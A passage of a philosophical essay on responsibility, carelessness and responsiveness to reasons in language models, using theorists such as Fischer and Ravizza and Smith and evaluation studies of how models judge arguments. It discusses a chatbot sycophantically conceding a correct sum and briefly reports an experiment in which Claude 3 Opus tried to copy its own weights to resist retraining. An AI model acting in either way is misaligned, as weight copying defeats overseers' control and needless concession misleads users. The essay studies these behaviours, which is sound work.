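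Gary Watson takes a middle position by distinguishing two senses of responsibility. Bad behaviour is attributable to someone when it reflects what they are like. They are accountable for it when others can properly demand better of them and resent them for falling short. Watson thinks that psychopaths really are cruel, so their cruelty is attributable to them. But he thinks they are not accountable for it, because they lack the capacity for mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose. If "careless" works like "cruel", we could call someone careless even if they were unable to care, as long as we did not also blame them.

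Watson also imagines Psychlops, a simple creature whose only practical judgments are about what tastes good and how to get it. If Psychlops eats you, it is ferocious but not malicious. Dana Nelkin, whom Talbert is answering, doubts that a psychopath can show any more ill will than Psychlops, because failing to respect someone is different from disrespecting them. She supports this by imagining a kinder psychopath, who enjoys seeing other people have a good time and making it happen. Nelkin thinks he isn't kind, because he does nothing for anyone's sake, and that by symmetry the usual psychopath isn't cruel. Talbert replies that something very like gratitude would suit the kinder psychopath and something very like resentment would suit the usual one, whichever words we use.

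Talbert's best argument is against the view that an unused capacity makes a wrongdoer's attitude worse. Nelkin associates blameworthy indifference with being aware of something and still not caring. But someone who could have been aware of the moral reasons, and on that occasion was not, no more knowingly rejected them than the psychopath did. If blame requires knowing rejection, it requires actual understanding, and many ordinary wrongdoers would not be blameworthy. This is a good objection to that view, but it does not affect Hart's position, because Hart required capacity on the ground that it is unfair to punish people who had no real chance to do better.

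Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, uses Arpaly's own theory to argue for largely excusing many psychopaths. Levy grades an action's moral content by the reasons behind it: highest when someone acts for moral reasons, lower when they disregard moral reasons they are aware of, and lowest when such reasons do not register at all. A psychopath's violence has little moral content on this scale and so deserves less blame. Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who knows a foreign community's rules but does not think they bind outsiders. When she breaks a rule, she doesn't show the contempt for it that a member would.

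Levy uses this difference between knowing rules and accepting them to reinterpret an experiment. Aharoni and colleagues gave people a list of offences, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to sort the list. Psychopaths did about as well as everyone else. Levy objects that the task required participants to predict what most people would say, so they could succeed by knowing how others use moral language, without believing any of it. The same objection could apply when a language model sorts strong arguments from weak ones, because it has learned from a vast amount of text in which people did the sorting.

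Talbert and Levy disagree about how much blame a person deserves for ignoring reasons they could never have appreciated. But both discuss someone who appreciates reasons of other kinds, and Talbert relies on this to distinguish the psychopath from Psychlops. Even Talbert's view therefore only partly supports the absence reading. A person may not need the capacity to appreciate the particular reasons they disregard, but they do need a fairly rich capacity to weigh reasons of some sort. A chatbot that could weigh none would at best be like Psychlops.

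### Whether every chatbot would be manipulative

In the 2024 article, Klenk raises the main objection to the indifference view, that it may imply that generative AI is necessarily manipulative. If a system cannot aim to reveal reasons, then on this view all its goal-directed influence is manipulation. A chatbot that shows a pupil why 17 times 24 is 408 would then manipulate her, just as it would manipulate her parents by texting them for money in her name. As Klenk says, this would blur the line between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

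Klenk was less troubled by such results earlier. In the 2020 paper, Klenk argued that some software must be manipulative, because an intention to maximise a behaviour rules out any intention to reveal reasons for it. A year later, Klenk considered the objection that many sellers would count as manipulators, since they don't aim to show buyers their reasons, and replied that manipulation need not be wrong. That reply may be fair for sellers, but if the arithmetic lesson and the fraudulent text involve equal indifference to reasons, that indifference cannot explain why only the text is objectionable.

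The function reading offers a better reply, because a system without aims of its own can still produce things that have functions. Suppose developers train a tutoring program by testing whether pupils can later solve new problems unaided. Training would keep explanations that reveal reasons, since little else would raise the score, and revealing reasons would plausibly be their function. The claim about crowding out is therefore too strong, because whether reasons are crowded out depends on what the developers maximise. Klenk could object that the program reveals reasons only as a means to a better score. But a heart pumps blood only as a means to keeping the animal alive, and pumping is still its function. However, the politician's arguments also reveal reasons as a means to something else, so anyone who defends the tutoring program in this way will find it hard to fault her.

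One could instead add a capacity condition, so that a system is careless only if it could have chosen its influence because that influence reveals reasons, but did not. Being a machine would then not be enough to make a system careless. A system without the capacity would be neither careful nor careless, and a system with it might be careless only on some occasions.

The problem with requiring an ability to recognise good reasons is that it excuses the systems that seem most indifferent. A recommender that compares only watch time could never be careless, however badly it misled people, while one that could recognise good reasons but sometimes failed to use them could be. A company could even protect its product from the charge of carelessness by leaving that ability out.

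We can reduce this problem by blaming the company, whose staff have the capacity the product lacks. Leaving the ability out of the product is then like the drunk driver's decision to drink. The shop owner could also have checked the web page before letting the tool publish it. But Klenk also worries about manipulation that emerges from a system's automated behaviour without anyone intending it. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen it either, then nobody counts as careless on an account that requires a capacity.

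The people affected could still complain of manipulation. In 2022 Klenk gave a separate account of manipulated behaviour, defining it as behaviour explained by an injustice. If Iago were a robot, whatever is wrong with Othello's belief about Desdemona would still be wrong with it. So one could refuse to call a machine careless and still think that it wronged someone, or at least that someone suffered a wrong through it.

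### Five cases compared

The table below applies the three readings to the cases discussed so far, taking the absence reading literally. On that reading a thermostat is careless, because reasons never guide it, and hardly anyone will accept that. We could limit the reading to things that weigh reasons of some sort, as Talbert's argument suggests. That would exclude the thermostat, and probably a recommender that only compares watching times. The toddler might well still count as careless, because the toddler does think the ball is worth chasing.

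| Case | Capacity reading | Absence reading | Function reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not careless, because it cannot respond to reasons | Careless | Does not apply, because it is not influencing anyone |
| Recommender that selects for watching time | Not careless, if it cannot recognise reasons | Careless | Indifferent, because its recommendations are there to hold attention |
| Toddler who runs into the road | Not careless | Careless | Does not apply |
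| Driver who forgets the brakes | Careless | Careless | Does not apply |
| Chatbot that gives up a correct sum | Careless only if it could have kept to the sum | Careless | Indifferent, if the function of its apology is to please the user |

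## What it takes to have a capacity to respond to reasons

Nobody can learn from a single conversation whether the chatbot could have kept to the answer 408. The driver could have remembered her brakes but forgot them, so one failure does not show that a capacity is missing. Nor does one success show that one is present, since a program that answers "408" to every question will get this sum right. Philosophers therefore usually treat a capacity as a pattern in what someone would do across many possible situations, most of which never arise.

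Roughly, you do something in a reasons-responsive way if you would refrain from doing it in a range of possible situations where you had sufficient reason not to. Jingbo Hu, in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance*, calls this the modal conception ("modal" means to do with what is possible). In Hu's example, Emma is playing a video game. If her best friend rang needing a lift to the hospital, she would stop playing for that reason. Emma is therefore responsive to reasons while she plays, even if nobody rings.

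### Weak, moderate and strong responsiveness

The phrase "a range of situations" doesn't specify how many. Fischer and Ravizza distinguished three grades of responsiveness to reasons. They applied these to the process that actually produces an action, which they call the mechanism, and not to the whole person, because of a kind of case that Harry Frankfurt invented. In Hu's version, Jones is deciding whether to cheat in an exam. A neuroscientist has secretly put a chip in his brain and will make him cheat if he shows any sign of deciding not to. Jones decides to cheat on his own, so the chip does nothing. He could not have avoided cheating, yet many people think he is responsible, because his own deliberation produced the act. Fischer and Ravizza would ask what that deliberation would have led to if Jones had had different reasons and nothing had interfered.

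- A mechanism is strongly responsive if, whenever there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, it would lead the agent to recognise that reason and act on it.
- It is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it would do so.
- It is moderately responsive if it would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

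Strong responsiveness is too strict a requirement, because it would excuse everyone who knowingly does the wrong thing out of weakness. Weak responsiveness is too easy to satisfy. A driver who would cancel a trip if the chance of brake failure were 40 percent, but not if it were 60 percent, is weakly responsive because she would act on one sufficient reason, yet she does not understand the danger. Fischer and Ravizza therefore settled on moderate responsiveness, which requires much more receptivity than reactivity.

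Fischer and Ravizza defended the low demand on reactivity by arguing that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele's best-known counterexample is a man with agoraphobia who has not left his house for years and misses his daughter's wedding next door, though he sees that he has excellent reason to go. He would run outside if the house were on fire, so he is reactive enough for Fischer and Ravizza, but it seems wrong to conclude that he could have gone to the wedding. Similarly, a chatbot might always register that a bare contradiction is a weak reason to change its answer, but stick to its arithmetic only when the user mentions that a patient's dose depends on it. We would hardly say that it could have kept to 408 in an ordinary conversation.

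Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit give a stricter account, on which someone has the capacity to respond to reasons in a situation if they would respond in most situations like it. A failure is then an exception to how they normally behave. This account deals better with the man with agoraphobia, who lacks the capacity because he would stay indoors in nearly every situation like the wedding. McGeer and Pettit also think the capacity depends partly on other people, because the prospect of having to answer to them keeps us alert to reasons we might otherwise neglect. Reproach works differently on a chatbot. "You should have stood by your answer" becomes part of the text it processes for the rest of the conversation, but ordinarily leaves its weights unchanged and may only produce another apology.

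### Smith on having the answer and not thinking of it

In *Rational Capacities*, the philosopher Michael Smith asks how having a capacity without exercising it differs from lacking it. He took the problem from Gary Watson, who imagines a woman taking a drink that will leave her unfit to meet her obligations. She may be reckless and accept the consequences, be weak-willed and drink against her better judgment, or be compelled by a desire she cannot resist. Watson doubted that we could distinguish weakness from compulsion by asking what she could have done at the time, since someone whose will is weak enough can't resist either.

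The chatbot's 418 raises the same problem. Even if the model registered that the complaint was worthless and conceded anyway, we would still need to ask whether it could have refused.

*Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (Hieronymi, 2007) sets out Smith's answer, which begins with an easier case. During a philosophical argument, someone asks John a crucial question and he fails to answer it. In one version, Blanking John, the answer comes to him on the drive home and he thinks "of course!" In another, Ignorant John, he finds the answer that evening by reading papers on the topic. Smith thinks that Blanking John could have answered at the time and Ignorant John could not.

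We can't explain the difference between Blanking John and Ignorant John by saying that Blanking John came closer to answering. Fluky John gets the answer in a flash and has no idea why, and the change in Ignorant John's brain that would have given him such a flash might be tiny, smaller even than the change Blanking John needed. Smith concludes that no single possibility can show a capacity, because capacities show themselves in "whole rafts of possibilities". We have to imagine asking each John many similar questions, with the wording, timing and exact content slightly changed. Only Blanking John would get them right.

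Smith adds that one underlying structure must explain the correct answers. If John's brain stored a separate reply for each question, he would give the right pattern of answers without having the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, make a similar point about models. A model that looked up its sums in a table of memorised problems would not be competent at addition, whereas one that had learned a general method could be, even if people add differently. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for assuming that a model's method doesn't count because it isn't ours. Smith's condition can therefore be a problem for a model that has memorised many arguments along with the usual verdicts on them, but not for one that merely weighs arguments in an unfamiliar way.

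### Which situations count as similar

All these accounts depend on which possible situations we look at. Suppose the chatbot sticks to a correct sum in 95 of 100 conversations where the user contradicts it calmly, but in only 20 of 100 where the user is angry, and that most users are calm. The user who wrote "you're wrong" was angry. By McGeer and Pettit's test, the chatbot had the capacity if "situations like this one" means conversations in which somebody contradicts a correct sum, but not if it means conversations with angry users.

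Fischer and Ravizza would tell us to hold the mechanism fixed, but that only helps if we know whether anger involves a different mechanism. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, doubts that anyone knows how to identify the mechanisms behind an AI system's actions, let alone decide whether they are sensitive to reasons. Smith tells us to consider only the relevant properties of the brain, but we still have to decide which properties are relevant.

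A more promising rule is to group situations by the reasons present in them. Anger is no reason to change the answer to a sum, so calm and angry contradictions belong in the same group, and a capacity to respond to reasons should work in both cases. Otherwise we could excuse any failure by describing the situation narrowly enough. Separate figures for each situation are still useful because they show where the capacity fails. They also fit Coates and Swenson's view that an agent is more responsible when the situations in which it would have responded are closer to the actual one.

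A further difficulty is that "can" has a general and a more particular sense. The driver can drive in the general sense even when she is asleep, because she has learned how and hasn't forgotten. But she can't drive while asleep, and nobody would call her careless for failing to. So carelessness seems to require having the ability on the particular occasion, which a good average over many occasions doesn't guarantee.

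Smith is looking for an ability of this more particular kind, which the person has at the time and with roughly their actual psychology. Hieronymi doubts that blame depends on anything so specific to the person and the moment. People usually become better writers or runners because someone expects more of them than they can yet do, and she sees no reason why moral demands should be different. On her view, these demands need not be adjusted to each person, just as a composer writes a hymn for the range of an average congregation. People are subject to them if they have the general capacities that relationships require, such as forming and revising beliefs, reflecting on their own reasons and recognising that other people have reasons too. For Hieronymi, then, whether the chatbot could have withstood this angry user matters much less than whether it has those capacities, and it might track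 arithmetic very well without them.

### Masked capacities

A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it would survive a fall. Philosophers say the foam masks the glass's fragility. A capacity is masked when it is present but something in the circumstances prevents its exercise, as when a student who knows the material fails an exam because of nerves.

Millière and Rathkopf apply the idea to language models by adapting an old distinction from linguistics between performance and competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers often warn against inferring competence from good performance but rarely against inferring incompetence from bad performance. They describe three things that can hide a model's competence.

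A task may demand an ability beyond the one being tested. Hu and Frank compared two ways of testing whether models know that "every child has studied" is grammatical and "every child have studied" is not. Asking a model which sentence is better often gave worse results than checking which one it assigned the higher probability. Answering the question required the ability to make explicit judgments about grammar, which is different from sensitivity to grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model trained only to predict text could not answer a psychological test in the required format but showed the relevant competence in its probabilities.

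A model may also have too little computation for a problem. Many models do better on hard problems when they can write out intermediate steps, as people do with pen and paper. Finally, one process inside the network may interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face) and found that it could learn a general method and still do badly on new problems because answers it had memorised earlier interfered.

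It is often unclear whether a task's demand is part of the capacity being tested or extra to it. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse at letter puzzles, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly for separate reasons. Millière and Rathkopf suggest looking at the cause of the failure. If the cause lies in parts of the system that play no role when the model succeeds, it is masking the competence.

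This test gives different results for receptivity and reactivity, the two halves of responding to reasons. Suppose a tendency to please users makes the chatbot write 418 although something in it registers that the complaint is weak. The tendency masks its receptivity, because it can recognise that a reason is weak without saying so. But we can't so easily say that the tendency masks its reactivity. A standing tendency to go against the reasons one has recognised looks like a lack of reactivity, as it does in someone with a washing compulsion. We would need experiments on models' internal states to find out whether they recognise more than their answers show.

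Appealing to ideal conditions also makes it easy to excuse too much, since almost any system succeeds if conditions are ideal enough. But people are often given the same leniency. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses the tendency to judge other systems against an inflated picture of human competence, so that a model must be nearly perfect at grammar while people's slips don't count. It recommends either discounting some of the model's errors too or counting human errors made under matching conditions. A fair test of the chatbot would therefore include human tutors facing the same angry users. Some of those tutors would presumably give up a correct sum too.

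### Rare errors and sampled answers

Chandra Sripada's "fallibility paradox" is a problem for theories that base responsibility on the capacity to respond to reasons, even when everyone agrees that the capacity is present. In his example, a woman performs a demanding psychological task over a very long series of trials. She is deeply committed to doing her best, and the processes behind her responses are extremely reliable, so she counts as responsive to reasons on every trial. But she is human and will inevitably make a few mistakes. These theories seem to imply that she is responsible for those mistakes, although she could not avoid making some.

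One reply is that she could have avoided each mistake, like the driver who remembers 98 times in 100, so she is responsible for each one but not for the fact that she made some mistakes. This is coherent, but it is hard to say what more she should have done on the trial where she slipped, since she was already trying as hard as she could. Another reply is that she briefly lost her capacity on that trial. But then the driver could say the same about the morning she forgot her brakes, and we could never blame anyone for failing to use a capacity they had.

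It seems better to accept that a capacity can go unused without any carelessness. The capacity reading allows this, because it implies only that an unused capacity is necessary for carelessness, not that it is sufficient. The driver differs from Sripada's woman because the driver had a week to write herself a note, while the woman had no precautions left to take.

The paradox applies directly to language models. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate procedure usually picks one partly at random. Suppose that, after the user writes "you're wrong", these probabilities give the chatbot a 97 percent chance of keeping its answer of 408 and a 3 percent chance of conceding. Over 100 independent runs of the same conversation, the chance of at least one concession is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

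When a person slips, we usually assume something about them was different, such as their attention. Here the model's weights, the text it was given and the 97 percent are the same whether or not it concedes. By any test based on the pattern, it had the capacity in every run, and only a random draw differed. It would be odd to call the model careless on the unlucky runs and careful on the others. If anyone was careless, it was more likely whoever decided how much randomness to allow.

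Always picking the most probable token would remove the randomness. But if the most probable continuation were a concession, the chatbot would then concede every time. Running the same conversation repeatedly therefore helps to distinguish an unlucky draw from a settled tendency. We can't do this with the driver because we can't repeat that morning.

Carolina Sartorio has raised a more general doubt about whether an unused capacity matters. Frank shoots his enemy out of revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that the man had five children to support. Insensitive Frank shoots his enemy for the same reasons, but would have done so regardless. If the two acts have the same actual causes, it is hard to see why a fact about what Frank would have done should make only Frank responsible. Hu compares such a capacity to the fragility of a glass that falls without breaking, which doesn't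 seem to explain anything that happened. Drawing on David Lewis's theory of explanation, Hu answers that we can explain an event by giving any information about its causal history, and that an agent's responsiveness to reasons provides such information. We may learn from it, for example, that the act did not come from hypnosis or addiction. On this answer, the capacity matters because of what it reveals about the causes of the act, so an investigator who could examine those causes directly would have less need of it.

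### When a model counts as trying

Older accounts of human ability often said that someone can do something if they would succeed when they tried. Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have adapted this idea to machine learning. They wanted an account on which reliable success is evidence of a capability, but failure need not show that it is missing and coincidental success does not show that it is present. Their example of coincidence is Kevin, who appears to be telling Ming vases from forgeries but is only separating worn vases from well-preserved ones. He will be right as long as the forgeries happen to be the worn ones.

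On their definition, a model can do something if and only if there is some set of background conditions, including the wording of the prompt and the way of picking tokens, in which it reliably succeeds when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing that thing. "Directed at" replaces "trying" so that the definition doesn't require the model to want anything. They suggest testing for it by altering the input. The output should change if the alteration matters to the task and otherwise stay the same. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail this test and checks how often the rest are right.

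This test works well for multiplication. If a model is trying to multiply 17 by 24, its answer should change when we replace 17 with 18, but not when we replace "times" with "multiplied by". A model that always forgot to carry would pass the test but still get most products wrong, so it would be trying to multiply and failing.

It works much less well for responding to reasons, where trying is hard to tell apart from succeeding. Suppose the capability is keeping one's answer in line with the arithmetic when challenged. Saying "You're wrong" doesn't change the arithmetic, so an answer that changes when the user adds those words fails the test for trying, and the evaluator discards it. The chatbot's answer of 418 would then not count against it. A chatbot that gave in 99 times out of 100 might get a perfect score on the one remaining conversation. Harding and Sharadin say we should be wary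 when a model tries only on a narrow range of cases. That warning matters far more here than it does for multiplication, because the discarded outputs are the ones we wanted to know about.

A model could still fail by conceding far too often, even if it concedes more often to better objections. The simplest solution is probably to use "if it tried" only for receptivity, where we can ask a model to compare two arguments and check whether it is attempting the comparison. For reactivity, we should count every concession, as the discrimination gap does.

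The words "some set of background conditions" raise a different problem, because those conditions could include a prompt that supplies what the model is supposed to work out. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a system's capability by the targets it can reach within set limits on work and input, and distinguishes this from assistance, a change to the task input that makes a target easier to reach. Suppose the chatbot sticks to its sums only if the prompt includes the rule "do not change an answer unless the user identifies a faulty step". It still has to recognise a faulty step, so the capacity is partly its own. If the prompt is instead "the answer is 408, so keep repeating it", the chatbot doesn't have to recognise a faulty step. A capacity that needs the rule is also of little use to ordinary users if they never see or write the prompt. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by also defining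 narrower capabilities, for which the evaluator holds fixed whatever will be fixed when people use the model.

### Whether the right pattern is enough

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would deny that reasons guided a language model even if it kept to its answers and revised them in the right pattern. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can take on commitments and own its actions, which in turn requires "intrinsic intentionality", meaning states that are about something for the system itself. When you think there is a dog in the yard, your thought is about the dog for you, and you are mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, and if the figure is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.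 On this view, picking tokens at random varies a model's outputs but doesn't make anyone their author. Having the model write out several lines of reasoning and select one doesn't help either, because it selects by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and does not recognise one line as the better reason.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons, of the grade Fischer and Ravizza call weak. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict, as they do for someone whose friend asks for an opinion on a mediocre novel. Sekatskaya thinks no fixed rule could settle such cases, so the model must weigh considerations. She also cites experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues on the model Claude 3 Opus. In one setting, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent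 of cases when it had information about new training that conflicted with its values, but in only 0.5 percent without that information. Its behaviour therefore depended heavily on a relevant consideration.

Keshet and Sekatskaya both think that free agency requires responsiveness to reasons, and neither thinks it requires an undetermined will. They disagree about functionalism, the view that what makes something a belief or a desire is the causal role it plays, not what it is made of. If Sekatskaya is right to accept functionalism, then a state that plays the same causal role in a model as recognising a reason plays in us is a recognition of a reason. Keshet holds that a state could play a complex role of this kind and still mean nothing to the system that has it. More behavioural experiments on models can't settle this disagreement by themselves.

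The best reply to Keshet is that a low-level description of how a model works doesn't tell us what else it is doing. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that models do nothing but predict tokens, since developers first trained them to do that. This inference overlooks post-training and treats the training objective as a full account of what the system does. Keshet claims that statistical correlations, and not reasons, govern a model's behaviour, which assumes that both can't govern it at once. The same reasoning would imply that electrical signals, and not reasons, govern human behaviour. Keshet also objects to functionalism that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it, but Sekatskaya's argument concerns the processing between input and output. She cites work by Gurnee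 and colleagues, who found that some models handle complex problems in a shared internal workspace before producing any text. Such a workspace is at least the kind of common structure Smith asked for.

The best reply on Keshet's side is that Sekatskaya's evidence is too easy to find. Weak responsiveness requires only one suitable possible situation, and Fischer and Ravizza themselves thought it was not enough for responsibility. Sekatskaya suggests that a model dealing with people must track their reasons, in the sense of what they want, and asks why a system that can respond to someone else's reasons should not respond to its own. A possible answer is that when the chatbot wrote 418, it was tracking very well what the user wanted to hear, and this led it away from the reasons for believing 408. Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their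 promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. A functionalist should take this seriously, because the tendency to notice and repair such conflicts is arguably part of the role that beliefs about reasons play in us.

Fleig-Goldstein takes a position between them. He agrees with Keshet that responsibility requires commitments and that a commitment is more than a disposition. You might be disposed to become a compulsive user of social media without being committed to it. Following Akeel Bilgrami, he says that someone committed to a norm must be ready to accept criticism for falling short and to try to do better. But he thinks we can detect commitments from behaviour, without first finding beliefs inside the system. He proposes looking for "meta-reflection", the capacity to change one's strategy when one's limits change, so as to keep performing as well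 as they allow. A chatbot that can no longer write out its working might check a disputed sum by its last digit and then say how unsure it was. That check rules out many wrong answers, but it would not rule out 418.

Readiness to accept criticism can't be enough by itself, since the chatbot that apologised for a correct answer was too ready to accept it. The readiness has to depend on whether the criticism is right. Meta-reflection may not be enough either. A chess program that searches differently when it has less memory seems to have something like it, though few people would say the program is committed to playing well. A chatbot could also adapt just as cleverly to please its users, so an evaluator would still have to find out which goal it was adapting to serve.

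## Whether language models tell strong arguments from weak ones

To find out whether a language model can tell good objections from bad ones, we need to know how often it revises its answers after sound objections as well as unsound ones. An unsound objection gives no good reason to revise, as when a user writes "you're wrong" about a correct sum. Evaluators often count how many times a model gives in to such objections and treat a low count as a good sign, but a model that never changed its answer would have the lowest count.

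### Separating discrimination from readiness to yield

The discrimination gap is the percentage of sound objections that lead a model to revise, minus the percentage of unsound objections that do. The table shows three invented models.

| Model | Revises after sound objections | Revises after unsound objections | Discrimination gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 0.25 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 1.5 |
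| C | 5% | 5% | 0 points | 0 |

Only B's behaviour depends much on whether the objection is any good. C ignores everybody, and A agrees with almost everybody. But if we knew only the third column, which we can call the caving rate, C would look best, B nearly as good and A terrible.

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Imagine that each objection gives the model an impression of strength. Impressions vary, but sound objections make a stronger one on average, and the model revises whenever the impression passes some threshold. A model with a low threshold yields easily. The index d′ ("d-prime") estimates how far apart the two averages are, whatever the threshold:

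d′ = z(revision rate after sound objections) − z(revision rate after unsound objections)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. For B, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, a difference of about 1.5.

The gap and d′ can rank models differently. A fourth model that caved as often as A, 85 percent of the time, but revised after 99.9 percent of sound objections would have a gap of only 15 points and a d′ of about 2, higher than B's. On the bell-curve picture, it discriminates better than B but has a very low threshold for revising. A user who received its needless concessions might still prefer B, so it makes sense to report both measures.

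Neither figure separates receptivity from reactivity. A model that recognised every bad objection but usually conceded anyway would score badly on both. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking a model to judge other people's arguments, so that it has no answer of its own to defend.

### Invalid arguments and misleading ones

An argument is invalid if its premises could all be true while its conclusion is false. "Air in the brake lines makes the pedal soft, and this pedal is soft, so there is air in the lines" is invalid, because a fluid leak would also make the pedal soft. It still gives the driver a good reason to have the lines checked. Most everyday arguments are like this, so an objection can be invalid and still give a good reason to accept its conclusion.

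A misleading argument supports its conclusion well, but the conclusion is false. Suppose a mechanic shows a driver who is worried about her brakes a certificate saying they passed inspection yesterday, but the garage has mixed up two vans. If she stops worrying, she has responded well to the reasons she had, although her brakes are about to fail. A test that marks a model wrong whenever it ends up with a false answer would count the same kind of response as caving. To measure whether a model can tell strong arguments from weak ones, evaluators have to sort objections by how much reason they give for revising an answer, rather than by whether revising it leads to the truth.

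### Rating political arguments

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four political science experiments with ten language models in place of the participants. The experiments were about motivated reasoning, which is judging information by the conclusion one would like to reach.

In one of them, from 2013, people read arguments for and against oil drilling or the DREAM Act, a bill about young immigrants, and rated each side's arguments from 1 to 7. The experimenters had chosen either strong or weak arguments for each side. When only one side's arguments were strong, a reader who recognises strength should have rated them well above the other side's. On drilling, only o3-mini and Mistral Small 4 showed something like this pattern, and on the DREAM Act only Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

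Another experiment, about a tax cut and an education bill, tests consistency. The arguments stayed the same, and only the surrounding information changed, such as which party supported the proposal. The ratings should also have stayed the same, but several models' ratings varied a good deal.

Pate and colleagues also treat a low correlation with people's ratings as a sign that models judge arguments badly. In the tax and education experiment, the correlation was close to zero. But since the arguments never changed, human ratings could differ between conditions only by chance or because of the party labels and similar cues. A model that rightly ignored those cues would fail to match the human ratings.

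It is fairer to compare how well people's and models' opinions follow their own ratings of the arguments, which is closer to reactivity. Pate and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of conditions that ratings and opinions rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The most consistent model, o3-mini, scored 0.67 and 0.66 in the two experiments that allowed the comparison, while people scored 0.79 and 0.90. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.66 means that ratings and opinions ranked 83 percent of pairs in the same order.

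These models were small or old by the end of 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer so often that none of the comparisons include it.

Choosing the better of two arguments should be easier than giving marks out of seven. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave 12 openly available models 13,952 such choices, drawn from 1,271 debate arguments on 20 topics. Crowdworkers had already made the same choices three times over, for logic, for rhetoric and for how far each argument helps to settle the disagreement. The researchers turned both sets of choices into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every argument a score γ such that

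P(argument 1 beats argument 2) = γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂)

An argument scoring 3 should thus beat one scoring 1 three times in four.

The best model, Llama-70B, reached a tau of 0.33 with the human ranking, so it ordered about two-thirds of the pairs the same way the crowd did. On the individual choices, which also allowed ties, it matched the crowdworker 53 percent of the time. Always giving the crowd's most common answer would have matched about 47 percent of the time. Two of the other models ranked arguments no better than chance, apparently because they kept choosing whichever argument came second.

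Llama-70B matched the crowdworkers' judgments equally well on logic, rhetoric and settling disagreement, with taus between 0.32 and 0.33. If it were good at spotting faulty inferences and unaffected by style, it should have matched them better on logic. Perhaps the model or the crowdworkers based all three judgments on one overall impression. A tau of 0.33 is also hard to judge, because only one crowdworker rated each pair and nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

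### Replies that changed someone's mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same post but only one had earned a delta. They told eight models to play the person who wrote the post and say whether each reply had changed their view.

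They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, kappa here equals the discrimination gap if we treat successful replies as sound objections. The gap ranged from 8 points for GPT-4o mini to 18 points for GPT-5.5.

The models differed much more in how readily they accepted replies than in how well they told successful replies from unsuccessful ones. GLM-4.7 accepted about 38 percent of the successful replies and 27 percent of the unsuccessful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84 and 75 percent. For both models, d′ is about 0.3.

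When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers instead of playing the poster, every model became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted only 24 percent of the successful replies and 17 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Its d′ fell from 0.31 to 0.23, even though its caving rate dropped by 58 points, which would look like a great improvement if it were the only measure.

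The researchers then looked for features of the text that predicted the verdicts. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. Replies that used different words from the original post, a rough sign of new content, did better with people but worse with models. Models were easier to persuade when the post often used "I" and "my", and harder to persuade when the reply used "we" and "our", but neither made a reliable difference to people.

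None of these features is itself a reason to change one's mind. Some of them correlate with reasons. A long reply with links probably contains more evidence than a short one without, so a model could be responding to the evidence. That explanation doesn't work for the number of times a poster wrote "my".

Purely emotional replies succeeded with 42 percent of people and 24 percent of the time with models. This difference is weak evidence, because only about 60 of the 6,032 replies were purely emotional.

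### Counterexamples to definitions

In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe, and Socrates asks whether you should return a weapon to a friend who has since gone mad. Philosophers have worked this way ever since. They propose a definition, look for a case it gets wrong, and repair the definition. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, had language models do the same for 20 concepts, including "friend", "weed" and "to lie". In repeated rounds, one copy of a model gave a counterexample to the definition and another copy revised the definition to handle it.

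The two authors and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced, and Opus judged the same 60. On average, the five people judged 32 percent valid, compared with 60 percent for Opus.

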